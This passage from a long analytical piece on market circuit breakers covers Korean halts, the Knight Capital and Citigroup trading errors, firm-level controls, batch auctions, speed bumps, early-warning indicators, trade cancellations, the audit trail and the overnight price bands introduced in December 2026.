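Korea also offers researchers a run of halts under a single rule, some at the opening and others in the middle of the day, alongside days when the index fell more than 5% and triggered only the sidecar, which the United States can't offer. The Korea Times reported in *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) that the sidecar started at 11:33 a.m. on 23 November, for the second session in a row, and that the index was down 5.11% a minute later. A study comparing how prices moved on both kinds of day while the index was down between 5% and 8% would have a better chance of finding a magnet effect, or ruling out a large one, than any published study of March 2020.

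None of the halts kept Korean shares from falling over the longer run, and circuit breakers are not meant to. The KOSPI fell about 32%, from 6,212 just after the halt of 28 July began to 4,211 on the morning of 23 November.

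## The case for stopping faults at the firm or slowing all trading

A price band or a market-wide halt acts only after trades have moved the price. Some critics think this is too late, because by then a faulty program may have bought or sold far more than its owner can afford. They would rather check every order before it leaves the firm. Their best example is the failure of the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012.

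### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg, which after that could no longer stop by itself.

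The NYSE was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight wrote code that reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. From 27 July it installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. An order with the flag would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

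Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that identified the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After trading began at 9:30, Power Peg processed 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders to the exchanges to fill them. These led to about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks that it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

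Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, it removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

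### Why price-based pauses did not contain it

The single-share pause of June 2010 was in force that day, but it did not apply until 9:45 a.m., a third of the way through the 45-minute episode. After that, a covered share had to move 10% within five minutes to trigger a pause. The SEC reported that 37 stocks in which Knight made up more than half the trading moved more than 10% over the full episode. It gave no such figure for the other 117. Knight's purchases and sales also nearly balanced, so they had little effect on the index that triggers a market-wide halt.

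The price bands that began in April 2013 might have caught more of these moves, since they are 5% wide for the largest shares. But steady buying or selling can move a share's price a long way without reaching them. A pause also stops trading in only one share, so Knight's router would have kept trading the others and could have started again in the paused share once it reopened.

A limit on the firm's position would have worked much faster. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, the $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second if Knight had connected it to the router. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped them in about 40 seconds.

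### The rule Knight had already broken

The SEC had required limits of this kind since 30 November 2011 under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers use their access. Some brokers had let customers send orders under the broker's identifier with no checks. The legal news service JD Supra reported that the rule banned this "naked" access.

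The rule requires each of these firms to:

- block orders that would take a customer over its credit limit or the firm over its capital limit
- block orders that appear to be duplicates or have an obviously wrong price or size
- check that its orders comply with other regulations
- review its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

In 2011, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether others had similar weaknesses.

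Critics can therefore argue that the rule failed its first major test. Each firm chooses its own limits and judges its own controls, and the SEC may learn of a mistake only after the damage. Supporters reply that Knight broke the rule, and they can cite the SEC's statement in its order that a second technician's check could have prevented the episode. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was nearly forty times larger and gave every other broker a strong reason to install working limits. But Knight had the same financial reason before August 2012, so the threat of a loss isn't enough unless somebody competent inspects the controls.

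The Market Access Rule remains in force, and in 2025 the SEC applied to extend the approval for its paperwork requirements. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the Order Protection Rule, which generally prevents trades at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the proposal would also make conforming changes to the Market Access Rule and other provisions that refer to the Order Protection Rule.

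### Exchange systems and kill switches

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), a separate rule the SEC adopted in November 2014, covers exchanges, FINRA, clearing agencies, the processors of the public data feed and the larger alternative trading venues. These organizations must make sure their systems have enough capacity, test them, keep backups and correct faults promptly. They must also notify the SEC of serious faults immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours.

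Regulation SCI protects the market against a failing exchange but does not cover brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Market Access Rule remains the main federal safeguard against a failing broker.

A kill switch is a middle option that lets an exchange cancel one firm's waiting orders and block new ones while everyone else keeps trading. American exchanges widely introduced kill switches after Knight's failure. On the NYSE, the firm that enters the orders can use the switch and, with its permission, so can the clearing firm that guarantees its trades. American share exchanges also let firms set exposure limits in advance, and automatically cut off a firm that reaches its limit. European Union rules in force since January 2018 require both algorithmic trading firms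 and exchanges to have a kill switch, which an exchange can use at a member's request or after suspending the member.

Exchanges are wary of using the kill switch on their own initiative because each sees only the orders that reach it. Knight's orders went to several venues, and buying 80 stocks while selling 74 could have been an ordinary trade in a large portfolio. Cutting off a healthy market maker would remove its bids from the order book and leave it unable to hedge its existing positions. If the firm sets its own limits in advance, the exchange avoids most of this guesswork.

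A switch at the firm itself depends on staff deciding to use it. Knight could have disconnected the router, but the SEC found that it had no guidance for staff on when to do so. Disconnecting it unnecessarily would have lost Knight some business, but leaving it connected while staff looked for the fault cost an average of about $10 million a minute. Staff are much more likely to disconnect in time if the firm has told them in advance that they don't need to understand the problem first.

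### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Unlike Knight, which had few checks on its router, Citigroup's London trading business had several layers of checks on 2 May 2022, when a trader there tried to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

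The trader checked one field on the screen, which should have shown the basket's value. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used a default price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, which the trader took for the intended $58 million sale.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. Traders can override soft blocks, which produced most of the warnings, but not hard blocks, which produced the rest. One soft block covered the total value of the basket, but its message stated only that the value was unavailable because market data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

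| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was set to spread its sales over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

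Controls that nobody could override stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, while the soft blocks stopped none of it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2024) that traders could easily click through the pop-ups. It also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them.

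People watching the market did little better. The desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not escalate them. While prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why, but did not connect the fall to Citigroup's own orders. Another monitoring team sent an e-mail about 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the mistake first, after seeing a short position of $800 million where there should have been a long one.

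Both regulators said a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The London desk got a $4 billion limit eleven days after the mistake, but that limit alone would allow a $3 billion error, more than twice the amount Citigroup sold that morning. A limit has to leave room for genuine large trades, so it can't block every harmful mistake. Citigroup therefore also cut its limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and blocked orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume.

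Firms can also let their controls go out of date, as the exchanges did with the old point triggers. One Citigroup control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order started. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and did not review it until after the mistake two years later.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised on the case.

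### Crashes without a faulty firm

Checks at the firm can't stop a crash that involves no error. The mutual fund company behind the big E-mini sale of 6 May 2010 meant to sell, so a check for mistaken order size would probably have let it through. Supporters of these checks can answer that a firm should also limit the pace of a sale, and a minimum price or duration would have slowed that algorithm considerably. But other committed sellers supplied more than half the net selling before the low, and no control at the fund's broker could have taken account of them.

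Firm-level stops can also make a crash worse when many of them trip together. The shutdowns of 6 May 2010 protected each trading firm but emptied the order books for everyone else. A market-wide halt at least stops sellers at the same time as buyers. Firm-level checks work well against errors like those at Knight and Citigroup, but they are a poor substitute for halts on a day like 6 May.

### Trading in batches

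Some economists would slow all trading, even when nothing has gone wrong. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim set out the best-known plan in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive. When the E-mini rises, offers to sell SPY at the old price are too cheap, and the first trader to reach them makes a profit. The market maker that posted the offers races to cancel them first. Because it loses money when it is too slow, it quotes wider spreads and fewer shares.

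The three economists found that faster computers had cut the typical duration of a gap between E-mini and SPY prices from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit per gap had hardly changed. They proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions a fraction of a second apart, for example every tenth of a second. Nobody would see the orders until the auction. The exchange would then find the price at which the most shares could trade, and every trade would happen at that price.

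Suppose that in one tenth of a second, buyers bid for 300 shares at up to $25.10, 200 at up to $25.05 and 400 at up to $25.00. Sellers offer 400 shares at $24.90 or more, 300 at $25.00 or more and 300 at $25.08 or more.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.90 | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| $25.00 | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| $25.05 | 500 | 700 | 500 |
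| $25.08 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |

The auction price is $25.00, and 700 shares trade. The buyers at $25.10 and $25.05 get all their shares and pay less than they offered. The buyers at $25.00 get 200 of the 400 shares they wanted, and the rest of their order waits for the next auction. An order gains nothing by arriving a millionth of a second before another, so traders have to compete on price.

Batching would do less to stop a runaway seller. Suppose a faulty program sells 600 shares in one interval, and the only bids are for 300 shares at $40.00, 200 at $39.90 and 100 at $39.00. The auction price is $39.00, the same as the last trade would have been in a continuous market. Because the orders are secret, buyers can't respond to the imbalance until the next auction, whereas a reopening auction after a halt shows them the likely price in advance. Batching could help indirectly if market makers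 who no longer fear losing speed races keep more bids in the book.

A practical objection to auctions is that an exchange adopting them might lose business to competitors that trade continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Supporters of auctions reply that many exchanges sell fast connections and data feeds, so their preference for continuous trading is poor evidence of what would suit investors.

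### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. IEX, which the SEC approved as an exchange in June 2016, sends them through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that delay, IEX can update orders whose prices follow the best quotes elsewhere before a faster trader can trade against them.

IEX's delay protects some orders from the race, but it is too short for anyone to find a fault. The bids for Accenture on 6 May 2010 took seven seconds to disappear, 20,000 times as long as IEX's delay. A delay long enough for a person to act would amount to a small trading halt for each order.

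Delaying only the traders who take existing quotes would protect market makers more than delaying everyone, but it raises a question of fairness. In February 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by the exchange operator Cboe to hold these traders' orders for up to four thousandths of a second. Supporters argued that market makers would quote better prices if they had time to cancel outdated ones. Opponents argued that the plan would favor one group of professionals over another.

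The SEC's 2026 proposal to rescind the Order Protection Rule could affect both slower designs. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) calls the proposal potentially one of the most significant changes to American share trading in two decades. The rule protects only quotes that traders can reach almost immediately, which leaves little room for a slow exchange. Repeal would make a slow exchange easier to set up, but other exchanges and brokers would also be freer to ignore its prices. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reported in October that changes to the wider set of rules could come in early 2027.

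### Slowing down on a warning

Another plan would slow trading in stages as danger signs accumulate, and otherwise leave it alone. In *Federal Market Information Technology in the Post Flash Crash Era*, Bethel, Leinweber and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared this to motor racing's yellow light, which slows drivers without stopping the race. They wanted regulators to use supercomputers to look for early signs of a crash.

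Their main indicator was VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume and measures how one-sided each bucket is:

VPIN = average of (difference between buying and selling volume ÷ total volume) over recent buckets

Buying volume means trades that an impatient buyer started, and selling volume means trades that an impatient seller started. If a bucket of 10,000 contracts contains 7,000 of selling volume and 3,000 of buying volume, its imbalance is 40%. A high average imbalance suggests that market makers keep buying from people who may know something they don't, which gives them a reason to leave the market. The second indicator, a Herfindahl index, measured how concentrated trading volume was. WatersTechnology's *Brownouts Over Blackouts* reports that both indicators gave strong warnings when the researchers ran them on data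 from before the flash crash.

This argument depends on whether the warnings are real. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who developed VPIN, reported in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (2010) that it rose in the hours and days before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko, in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), found that it reached no unusual extremes before the crash. They argued that VPIN is constructed in a way that ties it to trading volume and volatility, and that once they controlled for both, it did not help predict future volatility. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that their critics had tested a method they did not recommend.

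The critics have the better case as far as regulation is concerned. If VPIN rises mostly because trading is heavy and prices are swinging, an exchange can measure those things directly. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* also found that VPIN's method of sorting trades into buys and sells was less accurate than a standard one. Indicators chosen after the crash are more likely to appear to have predicted it, and a regulator would need to know how often they give false alarms on ordinary days.

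A false alarm would do less harm if it only slowed trading, but a graded system would have to cover every venue and probably futures as well. The NYSE's slow-downs on 6 May 2010 showed that problems can arise when one exchange slows and others carry on.

### Approving algorithms in advance

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, would intervene even earlier. In *Driverless Finance*, Allen (2020) argues that regulators should approve sophisticated financial algorithms before firms use them, without waiting for proof of harm. Her reasons are that a financial crisis hurts people who had no part in the trading and that a technology is hard to control once firms depend on it. Firms would have to explain an algorithm, stress-test it and consider how it might affect the rest of the financial system, but they would not have to prove it safe.

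Allen is also concerned about smart contracts, programs that carry out financial agreements automatically. She imagines a bank bond that turns into shares as soon as the bank's capital falls below a set level. If an error in the bank's own risk model wrongly puts its capital below that level, the bond converts before anyone can check, and the mistaken conversion could itself start a panic. She would therefore require a built-in circuit breaker that lets an arbitrator or regulator pause the contract. Unlike the market's automatic halts, this circuit breaker would depend on a person deciding to use it.

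Allen considers several objections to her plan. One is that approval would delay useful products, but she accepts the delay because she ranks financial stability above efficiency when they conflict. Another is that regulators could not understand the source code, which firms guard closely. The CFTC once sought access to high-frequency traders' code and gave up under industry pressure. Allen answers that regulators can run a program in a test environment and observe what it does. They could also hold "war games" in which several firms' algorithms trade through a simulated crisis.

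Shared tests are also a risk, because algorithms that learn from the same simulated crisis may all react the same way to a real one. Allen would change the scenarios regularly and include the algorithms' effects on one another. She still expects some failures, and wants firms to keep records that would let regulators reconstruct them.

A regulator testing Knight's new code in advance would probably have approved it, because it worked on all seven servers that received it. The failure came from an incomplete installation and old code that nobody had removed. War games look more useful for the fund's 2010 algorithm, which sold faster as trading volume rose. The algorithm would have seemed sensible in an ordinary test, but a simulation in which other programs passed the same contracts back and forth could have exposed the flaw.

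## The case for human judgement during the event

Price bands, order limits and the advance approval of algorithms all depend on decisions people make before anything goes wrong. Some critics would leave more decisions until the event itself, because people, unlike fixed rules, can then consider why prices are moving.

A share might fall from $52 to $36 in a few minutes because a faulty program at one broker is selling, or because the company has just announced that its main drug failed in a trial. In the first case, the exchange should stop trading until the broker has switched the program off. In the second, $36 may be a fair price, and a long halt only keeps people from selling. A price band responds to both falls in the same way, but an exchange employee could tell them apart by phoning the company, reading the news and checking whether one firm is doing most of the selling. In a wider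 fall, the employee could also check whether shares, futures and ETFs had dropped together or one fund had dropped alone, as a Vanguard fund did in 2010.

The events of 6 May 2010 partly support using human judgement during a crash, because the NYSE, which used manual auctions to slow trading in falling shares, had no trades to cancel. But a preset price move triggered each auction, and the auctions may have hurt sellers elsewhere.

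In *Preventing the Next Flash Crash* (2016), Ted Kaufman, who was a senator at the time of the crash, argues for stronger supervision. He took the crash as proof that markets need "active and informed regulators" and called circuit breakers a Band-Aid. His evidence was 24 August 2015, when they tripped nearly 1,300 times and shares in General Electric, JPMorgan and Ford still fell more than 20%. That is a fair complaint about the halts, but it doesn't show that officials would have done better. An official who spent one minute on each of those halts would have needed over 21 hours. Kaufman himself proposed better data and slower trading, rather than halts ordered by officials.

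Others care less about speed than about who is accountable for the result. Osnato, who spent thirteen years on the NYSE floor, wrote a letter to the SEC, *Comment on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading*, that lists human accountability among the things that must keep working under stress. Defenders of automatic halts see it as an advantage that nobody has to take the blame for a halt, but on Osnato's view that could equally be a defect.

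### Halts and suspensions that people still call

American rules leave several of these decisions to people. During the day, the exchange that lists a share can declare a regulatory halt, and every other venue must then stop trading it. Many of these halts are about news. A company that wants to release important news in trading hours must warn its listing exchange at least ten minutes beforehand, and the exchange's staff decide whether to stop trading while investors read it. Staff can also halt a share whose price they can't explain and keep it closed until the company has answered their questions. These halts depend on the reason for a price move, which a price band can't take into account. But Marshall, Rogers and Zechman found in their study of discretionary halts that outsiders often can't tell what the reason was.

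The SEC has broader powers under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days without a prior hearing. In September 2025 it did so with QMMM Holdings, a small Hong Kong company whose share price had soared, because unknown people on social media seemed to be driving the price up. The SEC can also stop all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days unless the President objects. In an emergency it can change its own rules at once, for up to 30 days in all.

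The best-known use of the emergency power came in September 2008, when the SEC banned short selling in about 800 financial companies days after Lehman Brothers failed. The officials had more time than anybody had in 2010, and they could ask why prices were falling. Even so, at the end of 2008 Christopher Cox, the SEC chairman and the ban's main author, said that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits and that, knowing what it now knew, the Commission would not do it again.

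### Which trades to cancel

The most contentious human decision of 6 May 2010 came after prices had recovered. That afternoon the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices more than 60% away from the last price before 2:40. Exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one at a price so far from the market that it must be a mistake. Their rules at the time had percentage guidelines but let officials depart from them when an event affected many shares, so traders could not have known the 60% figure in advance. The SEC later said the process had not been transparent to the people trading.

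The cut-off produced odd results for anyone who had bought during the fall. Take a share that stood at $40 at 2:40, so that the cut-off was $16. Two traders each buy 1,000 shares near the bottom and sell them two minutes later at $35:

| Purchase price | What the exchange does | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | Lets the purchase stand | $18,000 profit |
| $15 | Cancels the purchase but not the sale | Must buy 1,000 shares at, say, $39 to deliver them: $4,000 loss |

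The results for sellers were just as odd. A trader who sold at $15 got the shares back, but one who sold at $17 lost $23 a share. Some cancellations probably hurt nobody, since the one-cent bids were often market makers' stub quotes. But a trader who bid $15 on purpose was supplying liquidity the market lacked, and lost money for it. Traders who remembered that would have a reason not to buy in the next crash.

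On 10 September 2010 the SEC approved rules that took away most of this discretion:

| Situation | Trades that exchanges cancel |
|---|---|
| A single-share pause has started, share at $25 or less | At least 10% beyond the price that triggered the pause |
| The same, share above $25 and up to $50 | At least 5% beyond it |
| The same, share above $50 | At least 3% beyond it |
| No pause applies, 5 to 20 shares affected | At least 10% from the last price before the disruption |
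| No pause applies, more than 20 shares affected | At least 30% from that price |

Under a 30% threshold, the exchanges would have cancelled the cheapest sales of Procter & Gamble on 6 May. Those sales stood because the stock's low was about 37% below its 2:00 p.m. price, which did not reach the 60% threshold used that day. The 30% figure is no less arbitrary, but a buyer can now look it up before bidding.

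LULD has since removed most of the remaining need to choose which trades to cancel, because during the day a trade inside the bands stands. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (Griffiths, 2025), a white paper from the exchange MEMX, describes the cancellation rules as now a backstop for when a technical fault makes the bands wrong or unavailable.

On 3 June 2024, a software fault in one of the data processors disrupted the price bands, and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which normally cost over $600,000, traded at $185.10. The NYSE cancelled all trades made at or below $603,718.30 during a period of about a minute that morning. That cut-off is 3% below $622,390, the percentage the rules set for shares above $50. People still had to recognise the fault because the bands had failed, but they no longer had to choose the percentage themselves.

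### The audit trail

Anyone deciding in the middle of a crash would like to know who is selling. In 2010 no regulator could find that out quickly, and twenty days after the crash the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT is a single database that follows each order in American shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives it, through every change, transfer and cancellation, to any trade that results. Each customer has one identifier, whichever broker they use. Kaufman had asked the SEC for such a system in 2010, and he recalls that the heads of both agencies then talked of having it within three years. It took fourteen:

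| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | SEC proposes the CAT |
| July 2012 | SEC adopts the rule that requires it |
| November 2016 | SEC approves the exchanges' plan for building it |
| November 2017 | Exchanges miss the first deadline for sending data |
| Early 2019 | Exchanges drop their contractor and hand the work to FINRA |
| June 2020 | Brokers begin reporting |
| May 2024 | The last phase, on customers and their accounts, takes full effect |

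The 2016 plan estimated that the database would cost no more than $55 million a year to run, but by 2024 the budget was around $250 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the bill. Critics also disliked having a government database of everybody's trades. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

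Spending on the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) does not help officials decide faster during a flash crash, because the CAT would contain nothing about the crash that afternoon. The SEC's 2010 proposal would have required firms to report most data in real time, but after objections about the cost, the final rule gave them until 8:00 a.m. the next trading day. Regulators then wait until the fifth day for a version in which the system has linked the orders and firms have corrected their errors.

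The database should shorten the time needed to explain such an event afterward, because it routinely merges the kind of records that investigators had to piece together in 2010. But it does not cover futures, so it would not have shown the 75,000-contract sale or Sarao's orders. Since 2013 the SEC has also had a quicker tool, MIDAS, which collects the quotes and trades that exchanges publish. It shows price movements in fine detail, but not who placed the orders.

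### Supervisors with their own AI

The modern argument for human judgement is that software could help officials find out why a market is falling. Within a second or two, an AI system could read company announcements, compare futures with shares and look for a single dominant seller, then give a short explanation to an official, who would still make the decision. The idea is a successor to the Berkeley researchers' plan for supercomputers that watch for warning signs, but the AI system would search for the cause of a fall instead of predicting one.

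Surveillance teams already use AI for slower work. Since 2019, Nasdaq has used deep learning to flag suspicious trading patterns on its American stock exchange, and analysts review the alerts to investigate possible manipulation. An investigator can take weeks over an alert, so the system's success is little evidence of how well AI would make a decision needed within seconds.

The economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada urge financial authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms, so that a supervisor could ask a bank's system how it would react to a shock. But they also recommend emergency lending that starts automatically under preset conditions, rather than relying on officials alone, because a crisis among fast AI systems might be over before officials could respond.

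The proposal also needs data that supervisors do not have. An AI system could find a news story in a second, but it could not name the seller if the identities arrive the next morning and a different regulator holds the futures records. Each exchange can identify in real time the brokers whose orders reach it, so the tool would probably work best there, for the staff who call regulatory halts. However, each exchange sees only its own share of the trading. People can also ignore the tool's explanation, as the Citigroup trader ignored 711 warnings.

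### Overnight trading since 6 December 2026

On Sunday 6 December 2026, several American exchanges began trading shares through the night. They are now open from 9:00 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday to 8:00 p.m. on Friday, with an hour's break each evening, mainly so that investors abroad can trade in their own daytime. For trading between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m., the exchanges designed protections that rely much more on human judgement than the daytime rules do.

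The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out how a share's bands are calculated. The exchange that lists the share calculates them once, before the session opens, from the official closing price and the price of the last trade of at least a round lot (usually 100 shares) made by 7:45 p.m.

Lower band = lower of the two prices − 20%

Upper band = higher of the two prices + 20%

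For a share that closed at $50 and last traded at $52 at 7:45 p.m., the lower band is $40 (20% below $50) and the upper band is $62.40 (20% above $52). Those limits stay fixed all night, whatever happens to the price.

The bands must also be at least $3 from the reference price for a share that closed at $1 or more, and at least $1 for one that closed below $1. The $3 minimum sets the bands for shares below $15, so a $10 share can trade between $7 and $13. A $2 share could rise to $5 in one night and has no effective lower limit, because $3 below its price is below zero. For funds that multiply an index's return, the exchanges multiply both the percentage and the minimum.

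| | 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price | Average of the last five minutes' trades | Two prices, fixed for the night |
| Band for most shares above $15 | 5% or 10% | 20% |
| Price stuck at a band | Pause after 15 seconds | No automatic pause |
| Who can stop trading | Listing exchange, which must pause a stuck share | Listing exchange, if it chooses |
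| How long the stop lasts | Usually about five minutes | Until the session ends |

Venues reject any order outside the bands, but nothing further happens automatically. The listing exchange may call a regulatory halt if orders keep arriving outside the bands or if the bands are preventing the price from adjusting. In the exchanges' words, it has "the authority, but not the obligation" to do so. After it calls a halt, nobody can trade the share on any exchange until 4:00 a.m. at the earliest.

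Some overnight halts follow a timetable instead. According to *24-Hour Trading*, the law firm Cooley's summary of Nasdaq's guidance, trading in a company's shares will generally stay halted until 8:00 a.m. on the day a stock split, merger or similar change takes effect.

### Why the exchanges left it to judgement

In the filing that the SEC published in June, the exchanges said they expect too few traders at night for a useful reopening auction, so a pause would end with no good way to restart trading. They preferred to leave a halted share closed until the busier hours after 4:00 a.m. They also said that overnight venues already used 20% bands with no pauses, so traders would find the approach familiar, and that fixed bands spared the data processors extra work during a busy year of upgrades.

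The exchanges also expected prices to reach the bands rarely. Using data from Blue Ocean, the largest existing overnight venue, they counted securities whose prices moved 18% or more as a proxy for those that would reach 20%. On an average day they found none in the S&P 500 and about one elsewhere, accounting for less than 0.1% of overnight volume. They acknowledged that Blue Ocean already rejected orders more than 20% from its own reference price, so the data can't show how far prices would otherwise have moved. If the estimate is right, a listing exchange's staff would have about one case a night to consider, which is a manageable number.

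An average understates the workload on bad nights, however. Griffiths studied overnight trades in April and May 2025 and found that almost none in the larger, more heavily traded shares took place more than 10% from the reference price, except in the week of 7 April, during the tariff sell-off, which accounted for 97% of the value of such trades. In a week like that, staff who normally have one share to consider could have dozens at once, all for the same reason.

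### The problem of stale prices

If a price band stays fixed all night, a share's value can move away from it. The SEC approved the plan on 5 August after receiving no public comments. Six weeks later it held a public discussion of overnight trading. Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants thought the limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic values.

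Suppose that at 10:00 p.m. the company with the $50 share reports a failed drug trial, and its shares are now worth about $30. Trades below $40 are not allowed. Informed investors won't buy at that price, so the only buyers are people who haven't seen the news, and they overpay by about $10 a share. During the day, a pause and an auction would soon bring the price closer to $30. At night it can stay at $40 for six hours unless somebody at the listing exchange steps in.

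If the same share falls because of a faulty program, the band is too loose. The program can push the price from $52 to $40, a fall of 23%, before anything blocks it. During the day, a 5% band around $52 would stop the fall at $49.40.

Griffiths's paper gives the example of Nvidia, which traded between $83.66 and $87.98 on the night before trading opened on 7 April 2025, a range of only about 5%. Both prices were well below the reference price of roughly $93, because the bad news had already moved the market. A 20% band around $93 runs from about $74 to $112. From the night's low, Nvidia could have fallen only another 11% before reaching the band, but a mistaken buying program could have pushed it up by a third. Griffiths concluded that the reference price was a bigger problem than the width of the band, and recommended a moving reference price for the most active shares. MEMX has a commercial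 interest in overnight trading, since a related company supplies Blue Ocean's technology, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

The exchanges' main defence is that the bands end at 4:00 a.m. Companies usually publish results in the evening or before the market opens, so the 7:45 p.m. trade reflects some of the news, and most of the rest comes out after the bands have ended. If neither the 7:45 p.m. price nor the cut-off helps, staff can call a halt. This protects the uninformed buyer at $40, provided staff act soon after 10:00 p.m.

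Officials have a reason to hesitate before calling this halt, because calling it by mistake does more harm than mistakenly calling a five-minute one. It lasts until 4:00 a.m., so a halt called at 10:00 p.m. closes the share for six hours, and one called at 3:30 a.m. closes it for thirty minutes. An official who isn't sure whether a fall reflects news or a fault can wait for more information, while some investors go on buying at the wrong price.

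Having no published trigger price may have one benefit, since it should prevent a magnet effect. Investors might still rush to sell if exchanges develop a habit, such as always halting a share that has spent half an hour at its band.

Judgement at night also requires somebody to be awake. The agenda for the September meeting, reproduced in Markets Media's *SEC* (2026), included staffing models for overnight operations and overnight surveillance. A news halt depends on reaching the company, whose finance director may be asleep. Griffiths also suggested reviewing the rules on cancelled trades in light of overnight staffing. In 2025 those rules still allowed exchanges to cancel trades outside the daytime session when the price was far enough from the market. He wanted any trade inside the overnight bands to stand, because otherwise a buyer at $41 could face the same uncertainty as the buyers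 of 6 May 2010.

### Overnight falls in the whole market

Single-share bands can't replace a market-wide halt, and the market-wide breaker operates only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. Extending it overnight would be awkward, because nobody calculates the S&P 500 index then. Even so, two thirds of the traders and firms that answered a 2025 MEMX poll wanted it extended.

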